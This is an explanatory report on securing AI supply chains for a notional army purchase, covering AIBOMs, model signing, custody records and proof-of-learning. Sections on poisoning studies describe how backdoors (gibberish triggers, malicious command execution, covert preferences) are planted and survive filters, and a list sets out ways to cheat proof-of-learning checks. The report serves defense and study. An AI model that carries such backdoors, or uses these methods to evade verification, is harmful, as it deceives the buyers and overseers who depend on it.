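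- Each dataset: its name, purpose, content, identifier, hash, statistics, sensitivity and license, the software used on it and any dataset it came from. A provenance field covers the source and the methods of collection, cleaning and labeling.
- The infrastructure: the software needed to run the system, including firmware, and a link to a separate list of hardware if one exists.
- Security: the safeguards in place, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities.
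- Performance: security test results and operating measures such as uptime.

Some of these fields would help enforce the DeepSeek ban. The model description should name the models a developer fine-tuned or distilled (trained a new model to imitate), and the dataset provenance should explain how any synthetic data was made. But no field specifically covers compression settings, so the gap Liu and Tsai found would remain unless the buyer asked for those settings separately.

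Suppliers can write an AIBOM in SPDX or CycloneDX, two formats they already use for ordinary software. SPDX 3.0 describes models and datasets as separate packages and can connect them with a "trained on" relationship. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with a model card for training details. sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, a draft mapping for an open-source checking tool, puts each training dataset in a component of type "data". *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, from the law firm Foley, notes that standards for AI are still evolving, so a contract should define the AIBOM contents it requires.

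A shortened AIBOM for the imagined purchase might look like this in CycloneDX, with invented names and abbreviated hashes:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-20T09:00:00Z",
    "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Integrator" }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "hq-assistant-70b-4bit",
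      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." } ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "base-70b" }
        ],
        "notes": "Integrator fine-tuned; specialist firm compressed"
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "architectureFamily": "transformer",
          "datasets": [ { "ref": "web-text" }, { "ref": "army-docs" } ]
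        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "web-text",
      "name": "Public web text, base model training"
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "army-docs",
      "name": "Army documents, fine-tuning",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41be..." } ]
    },
    { "type": "firmware", "name": "GPU firmware", "version": "3.2" }
  ]
}
```

The army's technicians can check the first hash against the delivered file. They can also load the model to confirm its size and architecture, scan the server for unlisted software, rerun performance tests and query the GPUs for their firmware versions.

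The army has to rely mostly on the supplier's word for the "ancestors" and "datasets" entries. If the army supplied the fine-tuning documents, it can hash its own copy and compare the result with the second hash. A match would show that both sides mean the same documents, but not that the integrator trained on those documents and nothing else. The army has no copy of the web text, so a hash of it would be useful only if an investigator later obtained the dataset, and the sample doesn't include that hash. Even an honest supplier's AIBOM can contain gaps, since authors following the G7 guidance enter "unknown" when they have no access to the file they would need to hash.

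If a supplier won't disclose its data to the buyer, Foley suggests putting the details in escrow, sharing them under stricter confidentiality terms or hiring an outside reviewer. The outside reviewer would be the most useful option for the army, if the reviewer could see the training records and not just the finished AIBOM. Software that generates and signs an AIBOM during training could also reduce the reliance on the supplier's word.

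### Contract templates for "unbiased AI"

DoD already has contract language for requesting some of this information, though it was written for another purpose. In October 2026, DoD issued templates to implement President Trump's order against "woke AI", MeriTalk reported. The order requires the large language models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the templates, buyers may require model or system documentation and, depending on the use and risk, ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break the rules.

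Compliance with the order is mandatory, but DoD offices can adapt the wording to each purchase. An office buying the headquarters model could therefore request an AIBOM along with the neutrality documents, although MeriTalk's list of items includes neither AIBOMs nor hashes. The templates fit the targeting system less well because the White House memo behind them covers large language models and only recommends that agencies consider similar terms for other kinds of AI.

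## The 250-document poisoning experiment and records of training data

The training-data entries in an AIBOM are the hardest for a buyer to check, and omitting even a tiny amount of data from them can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues used only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models of four sizes. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

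The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens for the largest model in the experiment. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

### How the experiment worked

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

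The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team chose this behavior because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into an assistant. They gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly worse text. By the end of training, 250 or 500 poisoned documents produced an increase of more than 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at all sizes with 100 documents.

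"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the results differed somewhat by model size. In Anthropic's published charts for 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and ended with a rise of about 240, while the three larger models mostly ended between 400 and 500.

Several controls support the main finding. The team trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text. The team ran every setup three times, for 72 models in all.

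The researchers also tested a different backdoor, which made an existing open model, Pythia, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Pythia's scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a buyer who ran only those tests would have accepted the model.

The pattern held in fine-tuning too. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time at every dataset size. But the number depended on the training settings. Adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much each example alters the weights, changed the number needed from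 20 to 90.

The fine-tuning result may be more worrying for the imagined army purchase, because a contractor who labels thousands of examples for the integrator could easily slip in 90 bad ones.

### Harmful behavior and larger models

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior and not a very dangerous one. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. The largest model in the experiment was less than a fifth the size of the army's model.

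The backdoors were also fairly easy to weaken. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly reduced the German backdoor, and similar training nearly removed it from Pythia. But the team knew which behavior it had planted and aimed the correction at it, which a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't do.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behavior. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts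 on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

A backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but this one took many more poisoned documents than the gibberish experiment. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the data works out at about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the largest agent ran the program on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run with a rarer trigger, which had also worked less well at 0.1%. The army's server has no internet connection, so this backdoor couldn't fetch its program there, but one that did its damage offline could still work.

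The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small add-on sets of weights made by fine-tuning, reports that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, though this finding rests partly on single runs. By contrast, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival and found that clean instruction training removed more of it from larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. All of these models are much smaller than frontier models, and the results don't settle what would happen at that scale.

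### The filter arithmetic

Banerjee and Aarne also use the 250-document result to estimate how much an attacker would have to plant to get past a filter. If an attack needs *k* poisoned tokens to reach the training run, and a filter removes a share *r* of all poison, the attacker has to plant *k* / (1 − *r*) tokens. For a filter that catches 99.9%, their total is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set. That is 250,000 documents at 1,150 tokens each.

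To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter that catches 99% of them, an attacker would need to plant 25,000. Each additional nine in the filter's accuracy multiplies that number by ten, so the attacker would need 250,000 if the filter caught 99.9%. Filtering therefore helps even when poisoned documents are a tiny percentage of the training data, because planting 250,000 documents is a thousand times as much work as planting 250, and people are more likely to notice it.

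The calculation also rests on several assumptions, and some matter much more than others:

- *The count stays at 250.* The 100 trillion tokens belong to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights. Both numbers are about 385 times larger than anything in the experiment. This is the biggest leap.
- *Each document has 1,150 tokens.* Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680, which raises the attacker's total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. The conclusion doesn't change.
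- *The filter misses documents at random.* Similar documents tend to pass or fail together. An attacker who finds a style that the filter doesn't recognize might need only 250, while 250,000 documents in a style it does recognize might all fail.
- *The filter never removes clean text.* Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of clean text would throw away a trillion good tokens, about 3,500 for every poisoned one it caught.
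- *Developers collect every planted document.* In practice, they miss or discard most of the web.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments posted under web pages could get into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then inserted comments into saved copies of pages, without posting anything online. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages. At this rate, getting 250 documents into a training set would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which an automated campaign could manage.

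These were ordinary quality filters, and a developer could add one designed to catch poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. A modern data pipeline might therefore remove the poison used in the 250-document experiment but miss subtler poison.

### Keeping custody of a closed image set

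Filters look for bad content, whereas custody records show who supplied each item and who changed it. They are easiest to keep when one organization controls the data from the start. Suppose the Army builds a training set for the notional targeting system from its own drone images:

| Step | What goes into the record | What a later check can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | The camera hashes each image and signs the hash with the time and place | Images that someone altered or added after capture |
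| Transfer | The receiving station checks the signatures, signs a list of the images and stores them | Missing or substituted images |
| Labeling | The contractor signs a file that ties each label to an image's hash and to the person who made it | Labels changed after delivery, and who made a suspect one |
| Curation | Software logs every deletion, crop and format change, with hashes from before and after | Changes that nobody documented |

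The log in the last row is essential because cropping an image changes its hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches. The log has to connect the cropped file to the original.

The curators can hash the million image hashes in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single value remains. They can then sign that value and send it to the Army instead of the million separate hashes. Anyone who has it can check any one of the images with about 20 intermediate hashes, without seeing the rest of the set.

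The images should go onto write-once storage, which lets people read a file but never overwrite it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in separate places, periodically rehashing them and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. They admit that these measures slow the work down, which is one reason companies don't adopt them.

Standards exist for parts of this record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, has a format that lets a camera or editing program attach a signed history to an image. In 2024, the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published a common set of fields for recording a dataset's source, how it was produced and its permitted uses. These standards make records easier to compare but don't show that the entries are true.

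Even this closed system can take in bad data. A labeler can label a truck as a tank and sign the label. The Army could catch some of these errors by sending a sample of images to a second contractor and comparing the labels. An enemy could also paint a marking on vehicles it expects drones to photograph. The camera would still sign those pictures, even though the enemy had staged the scene.

### Web pages that change after listing

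A developer that trains on the web does not control the first step and often does not control the second. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten popular datasets. Partly for legal and privacy reasons, the curators of many such datasets published a list of web addresses instead of the files themselves, and each developer downloaded the contents later. In the meantime, a page could change, or its domain could expire and a buyer could put anything there. The developer would then train on material the curator had never seen.

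A second weakness affected sites that anyone can edit and that archivists copy on a schedule. An attacker who knew the schedule could edit a page just before the copy, leaving moderators no time to undo the change. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

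Both weaknesses have practical remedies. A curator can publish a hash of each item along with its address, and the team added support for checking these hashes to the most widely used download tool. However, a strict check also rejects pages that changed for harmless reasons. For scheduled copies, archivists can visit pages in a random order or wait long enough for moderators to reverse bad edits.

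A stored archive such as Common Crawl goes further, because every developer can download the same saved pages and compare hashes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest also recording each page's address and collection time. If the developer signs that information, an investigator can later tell whether anyone has altered it. But the saved pages include any comments people had posted before the crawler arrived, and a matching hash proves only that those comments haven't changed since then.

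### The May 2025 guidance

The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not legally binding, but its intended readers include defense contractors and the owners of national security systems.

The agencies recommend tracking the origin of data in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. They want organizations to hash data in storage and in transit, and whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision. Because web pages can change, they also advise curators to attach hashes to the raw data that a dataset points to.

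The agencies suggest that buyers who receive a finished model without its training data require the supplier to certify that the data contained no known compromised material. This is better than nothing, but the word "known" makes it much weaker, because a supplier that never looked for poison could sign the certificate honestly. The army would learn more by asking what the supplier checked, how it checked and what it found.

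### Poison that survives inspection

Recent experiments suggest that developers can't always find and remove harmful data by inspecting it, which makes custody records more important.

One difficulty is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. In one experiment, researchers told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to like owls too. The effect largely disappears when the two models start from different base models, so a developer can reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and avoiding data from models closely related to the one being trained.

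In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues developed an attack that gets around this precaution. They made datasets of short, ordinary-looking answers that made models trained on them favor a chosen person, religion or country, and the effect carried over between models from different companies. They tested 11 defenses. None of the filters with reported detection rates caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean ones. One filter was a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. After training on a pro-British dataset screened by this filter, GPT-4.1 still gave the United Kingdom as its favorite in 56% of answers. Similar filters caught every poisoned example in several older attacks.

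This is a serious result, but it applies to an attacker who controls a large share of the fine-tuning data. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and half the examples were poisoned in a version with a trigger. Success depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas in the 250-document experiment it depended on the count. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Someone posting on public websites could hardly reach such shares, but a vendor that sells the integrator a whole fine-tuning set could. The army can at least identify that vendor.

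The vendor could truthfully record which model wrote the answers but leave out the instruction that slanted them. The army should therefore also ask for the full instructions, although a dishonest vendor could falsify those too.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* why checking each dataset separately can also fail. They trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another model, instructed to speak German, had written in reply to a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists for other users added to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and not for other names. The model seems to have learned from the clean examples that the name made the difference.

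A similar effect appeared in a small image classifier, where adding correctly labeled images raised the success rate of a visual trigger from 9.8% to 60.5%. A dataset could therefore pass every test on its own and still cause a backdoor once the integrator mixed it with other data. A list of everything that went into a training run, and in what proportions, is more useful than a separate certificate for each dataset.

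### Tracing a bad source afterwards

Records are still useful after a compromise is discovered. Suppose the Army learns, a year after delivery, that a foreign intelligence service had recruited one of the labelers. Investigators could use the records in the table to find every label that person made and every version of the model trained on them. The integrator could then delete those labels and repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model. Without the records, the integrator might have to discard the contractor's entire output or guess which labels to delete.

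Removing a source from the base model's data is much harder. Deleting the files does not change weights already trained on them, and retraining a large model for one customer would be extremely expensive. The army might have to restrict what the model does or replace it. If the developer had also used the model to write training data for its successors, those models could be affected too, and the developer could use the record of which model wrote which data to decide what to check.

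Something other than a custody record has to prompt the investigation. Banerjee and Aarne say that methods for tracing a model's behavior back to particular training examples remain underdeveloped, so for now a tip about a source is probably a more realistic starting point than a strange output.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The defender loses that advantage if the developer has deleted the data. Storage cost is a weak reason to delete it, since 100 trillion tokens of plain text take up roughly 400 terabytes, which fit on about 20 large hard drives. Copyright and privacy are better reasons for not giving the files to a customer. A contract could let the developer keep them and give the army only signed hashes at delivery. An investigator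 could then confirm that nobody had altered the files since delivery, but not that the developer had trained on them.

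## The OpenSSF standard for signing model weights

Signing a finished model is much easier than documenting the data behind it, and the industry has had a common format for signatures since June 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification with Google, NVIDIA, the security firm HiddenLayer and others. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a single signature that covers a whole model, whatever its format or size.

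A model usually arrives as a folder. It contains the weights, often split across several files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the supplier signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. OMS avoids this by signing a list of all the files together:

1. The supplier's signing program hashes every file in the folder. It can also divide very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
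2. The program writes each file's name and hash into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the supplier's secret key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, often named model.sig, and the supplier publishes or ships that file with the model. The model's own files don't change.
5. On receipt, the buyer's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the delivered files again and compares the results with the list.

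Users of a hosted model have no files to check.

The army's technicians have to tell the program whose signature to accept. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS tool, says this setting has no sensible default. The technicians also need a trustworthy copy of the integrator's public key, the non-secret half of the pair, to check signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate containing the public key from NVIDIA's catalog service. Someone who took over that service could replace all three. The army would do better to get the integrator's key in person when it signs the contract.

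### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

Traditionally, a company creates one secret key and signs with it for years. This is simple, but the company has to guard the key and replace it if it is stolen, which Google (2025) says the average developer doesn't want to do. Google recommends Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services, as the default for models.

With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that connects the signature to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a public log that people can add to but not edit. The supplier ships the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model, so buyers can still verify the signature after the certificate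 expires. A company can also use the log to discover signatures it didn't make, but only if somebody there monitors it.

Public Sigstore is poorly suited to signing on a classified network. The signer needs an internet connection, and its public log would show that a military supplier had signed something and when. The army could probably verify a Sigstore signature offline if it had already loaded Sigstore's public keys, but it couldn't monitor the log offline.

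For one headquarters, a long-lived key makes more sense. The integrator can keep it in a hardware security device, which the OMS tool supports, and the army can load the public key by hand. Someone would also have to bring in notice of any stolen keys. The tool also supports private Sigstore installations, and DoD could run one inside a classified network with many signers, but that would be a lot of work for a single small integrator.

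### The time needed to hash 140 gigabytes

Before compression, the army's model takes up 140 gigabytes. Older documentation from Sigstore gives timings for checking a 14-gigabyte model, based on a single run of each test. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, timed the hashing of a much larger model, the 2.2-terabyte Llama 3.1 405B. Assuming that time grows in proportion to size, the army could expect roughly the following:

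| Test | Measured | Estimate for 140 GB | Estimate for the compressed 35 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 virtual processors, without parallel hashing | 14 GB in 11.8 seconds | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 48 virtual processors, in parallel | 14 GB in 1.8 seconds | 18 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2 virtual processors | 14 GB in about 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Schrock's large model | 2.2 TB in about 1,940 seconds | 2 minutes | 31 seconds |

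The last row is probably the best guide for a well-equipped server. Schrock's model was too large for the machine to keep in memory, so disk speed was the limiting factor. The 18-second estimate is likely too low, since the smaller model may already have been in memory when the test began.

Schrock also found that the size of the pieces hardly affected the time for the large model, but 1-megabyte pieces produced a manifest of about 700 megabytes, compared with half a megabyte for 2-gigabyte pieces.

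### Hashing on the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU after they load. Gan and Ghodsi want users to check a model every time they use it, because insiders can tamper with it at any point. They cite a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models. Ordinary hashing on a CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, works through the data in order, and they worry that users will skip a slow check. Some servers also load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, so a CPU check would require routing the data through the CPU first.

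Sentry uses thousands of GPU threads to hash small blocks of the weights in parallel, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Its fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the type of hash. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL, which had taken up to 26 seconds on the CPU. With SHA-256, a very common hash, no GPU tested was more than about 52 times as fast as the CPU, partly because modern CPUs have special instructions for computing it.

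These speedups would matter less to the army. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion weights, about one-fortieth as many as the army's model, and the speedups were measured against a CPU hashing in sequence. Splitting the work among many processors already saves much of that time. If the headquarters server can read only about a gigabyte per second from its disk, a faster hash won't make it start much sooner. GPU hashing would be more useful with faster storage, or for rechecking weights already in memory.

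Sentry hashes the weights as they are stored in GPU memory, whereas the OMS tool hashes files, so the integrator would have to sign a second set of hashes to use both.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, give another reason to move the check off the CPU: an attacker could change the weights after the CPU checks them but before the GPU uses them. Their design for Intel hardware would check and use the weights on the GPU. They write that this cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they publish no timings. Their sample code also checks the file and then reads it from disk again to load it, so an attacker could still change the weights between the two reads.

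### Who signs models today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, including a 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 that is close in size to the army's uncompressed model. The signature shows that NVIDIA released those files but doesn't prove that Meta trained them.

IBM's *Signature verification* gives commands for checking its Granite models through Sigstore, and IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it posts on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, reports that Google's Kaggle hub is adopting OMS as well.

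There doesn't appear to be a public count of signed models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, so even thousands of signed models would be a tiny share.

Signatures also go unchecked. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but users have to verify the signature themselves. The tianpan.co blog post *Sign Your Weights* (2026) describes startup scripts that load a model without checking its hash or signature. A contract that requires signed weights should therefore also specify who verifies the signatures and when.

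### Stolen keys and deceived signers

A thief with the integrator's secret key can sign any file as the integrator. Storing the key in a hardware device makes it much harder to copy, though an insider might still be able to use the device. After a theft, the integrator should create a new key, tell customers to reject the old one and sign its genuine models again. The army can't tell from the old signatures alone which ones the thief made, so its technicians should keep their own record of the hashes from each delivery.

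Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave attackers much less to steal, but someone who takes over the signer's account can still request a new certificate. To detect this, the company would have to notice the entry in the log.

An honest signer can also approve a bad model, for example if an insider replaces the weights after training but before the company signs them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signature at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so that signature alone can't reveal an earlier change.

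Early signing does not detect tampering during training, and Google says the guarantee from signing depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. The signature does provide a named party to hold responsible. The coalition suggests that buyers treat the signature as a claim by that party and trust the party less if the claim proves false.

### Fresh signatures after fine-tuning and compression

Legitimate changes to the weights also make signature verification fail. After the fine-tuning and compression in the imagined purchase, none of the weight files on the army's drive will match the developer's manifest, and the mismatch will look the same as one caused by tampering.

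To fix this, each party signs the model before handing it over. The developer signs the base model. The integrator verifies that signature, fine-tunes the model, and signs both the new version and a statement giving the hash of the version it started from. The compression firm does the same and records its settings. The army can then verify the firm's signature on the delivered file and follow the hashes back to the base model.

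This chain shows who vouched for each version, but the army still has to trust each company's account of what it changed. The integrator could test the compression firm's account by repeating the compression with the recorded settings. That test wouldn't work for the fine-tuning, which isn't exactly repeatable.

As of version 1.1.1, the OMS tool signs only the list of files and hashes, so the companies would have to put this history in separate signed statements. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests giving each model a single root hash, computed from the manifest, that other documents can use to identify it. An AIBOM could include this hash. How these documents should fit together is still under discussion. On GitHub, ralphbean asked whether the model signature should include hashes of the other statements.

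The integrator can sometimes leave the base model unchanged by putting its fine-tuning into an adapter, a small separate set of weights that the server loads alongside the original. IBM's *granitelib core r1.0* is a collection of such adapters, each with its own signature file. If the army received the base model in the form the developer had signed, it could check the developer's signature directly and would need a new signature only for the adapter. The adapter could still contain a backdoor, but only the integrator could have put it there, unless someone had deceived or compromised the integrator.

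### Checking again before loading

Suppose the technicians verify the drive on arrival and copy the model to the server. Six months later, an administrator replaces the weights. The original check can't detect this, so the swapped model will run unless the server repeats the check.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it. For the compressed model, the second check would add about half a minute to each start, which seems acceptable for a headquarters. The server should load the same copy it has just checked, because an attacker could change the file before a second read. Read-only storage would also make the file harder to replace.

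An attacker with enough access could replace the checking program instead. Hardware attestation may help to detect that.

### Malicious code and malicious weights

Loading a model file saved in Pickle, a Python file format, can run malicious code contained in the file. This is the serialization attack that DoD must address under Section 1512. According to tianpan.co, security researchers have removed hundreds of malicious models from public hubs, including some designed to get past the hubs' scanners.

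Safer formats such as safetensors store the weights as numbers with a description of their layout, so the loader has no code to run. The army can require such a format in the contract and set its server to reject pickle files even when they have valid signatures. But models sometimes come with separate program code, which the army would have to review like any other software.

Safe formats don't prevent harmful behavior in the weights either. A backdoored model can be an ordinary safetensors file, since the backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that changes to a few weights might have little noticeable effect until they reach a threshold and alter the model's behavior dramatically. If someone makes those changes after the integrator signs the model, checking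 the hashes will reveal them. If the backdoor was there before signing, the army will need evidence about how the supplier trained the model, or tests that can find the backdoor in the weights.

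## AIBoMGen and proofs of which data produced a model

One way to get evidence about training is to have somebody other than the supplier run it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype platform that does this and produces a signed AIBOM for every job. An engineer sends the platform a starting model, a dataset and some settings, but can't log in to the machine or run other code on it. The platform does the rest:

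1. A worker machine downloads the files into a container, a software environment closed off from the rest of the machine.
2. It trains the model and records the settings, the software and the use of the hardware.
3. It hashes everything that went in or came out, including the dataset, the starting model, the finished model and the test scores.
4. It puts the hashes in a signed record of the training step and writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that refers to this record.
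5. It signs the AIBOM with the platform's key and uploads the results to storage that only the platform can write to.

If a platform like this one had run the fine-tuning in the imagined purchase, the signed record would show whether the integrator used any data besides the army's documents. The record would identify the base model by its hash but would not show how that model was made.

Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were tiny jobs on one computer with a consumer GPU, and hashing takes longer as files grow. At the disk speed in Schrock's test, one machine would need about four days to hash 400 terabytes of web text. Many machines could share that work, so hashing would still take little time compared with training a large model.

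The prototype's restrictions are a bigger obstacle. It handles only classification and regression on tables and images in TensorFlow, so it couldn't fine-tune the army's language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues ban custom code because an engineer might use it to falsify the record, but developers of large models depend on custom code. The platform would also sign the record for a model trained on poisoned data, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne want filters as well as records.

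The buyer also has to trust the platform's operator, who holds the signing key and could sign anything. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. For fine-tuning on military documents, DoD could run it. But a large developer is unlikely to move the training of its base model to DoD's machines, and if the developer ran the platform itself, the army would again have to rely on the developer's own claims.

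### Why an honest re-run may not match

A buyer who doesn't trust the operator can repeat part of the training and compare the results. Rounding makes this difficult because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

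GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem. They split long sums into parts, and *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) points out that different accelerators combine the parts in different orders. The resulting differences compound from step to step, so the checker can't rely on comparing hashes. It has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a dishonest supplier can try to hide changes within that tolerance.

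### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints along with the order of the data and the training settings. The checker picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first of each pair and measures how far the result is from the second.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe several ways to cheat:

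- The attacker picks "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model.
- The attacker invents or reorders training examples so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction.
- The attacker glues the start of one run to the end of another and never mentions the data behind the second run's early steps.
- To hide the jump at the join, the attacker fills it with made-up checkpoints that blend the two runs.

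Su and colleagues tested a subtler attack, in which the trainer nudges each update toward a wrong answer as strongly as the check allows. They tried it while fine-tuning a small part of a language model with 4 billion weights. A version of proof-of-learning blocked the attack when the trainer saved every step. With 400 steps between checkpoints, the attack succeeded 31% of the time, and with 2,000 it always succeeded. Ordinary tests would not have helped much, since in a separate experiment the manipulation changed all ten targeted answers while the model's accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

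### The storage problem

Saving every step is out of the question for a large model. To resume training exactly, a checkpoint needs the weights and the state of the optimizer, the program that updates them. A common setup takes 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. For 70 billion weights, that is 980 gigabytes, or roughly 1 terabyte. If training takes 500,000 steps, the storage works out as follows:

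| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500,000 | 490 petabytes |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4.9 petabytes |
| 1,000 | 500 | 490 terabytes |
| 10,000 | 50 | 49 terabytes |

The checkpoints in the first row would fill about 24,500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, and those in the third about 25. But with 1,000 steps between checkpoints, a checker who suspects one step has to repeat every step from the previous checkpoint up to it. Rounding differences build up over those steps, so the checker must allow a larger mismatch. If the result still doesn't match, there are no intermediate weights to show where the run diverged.

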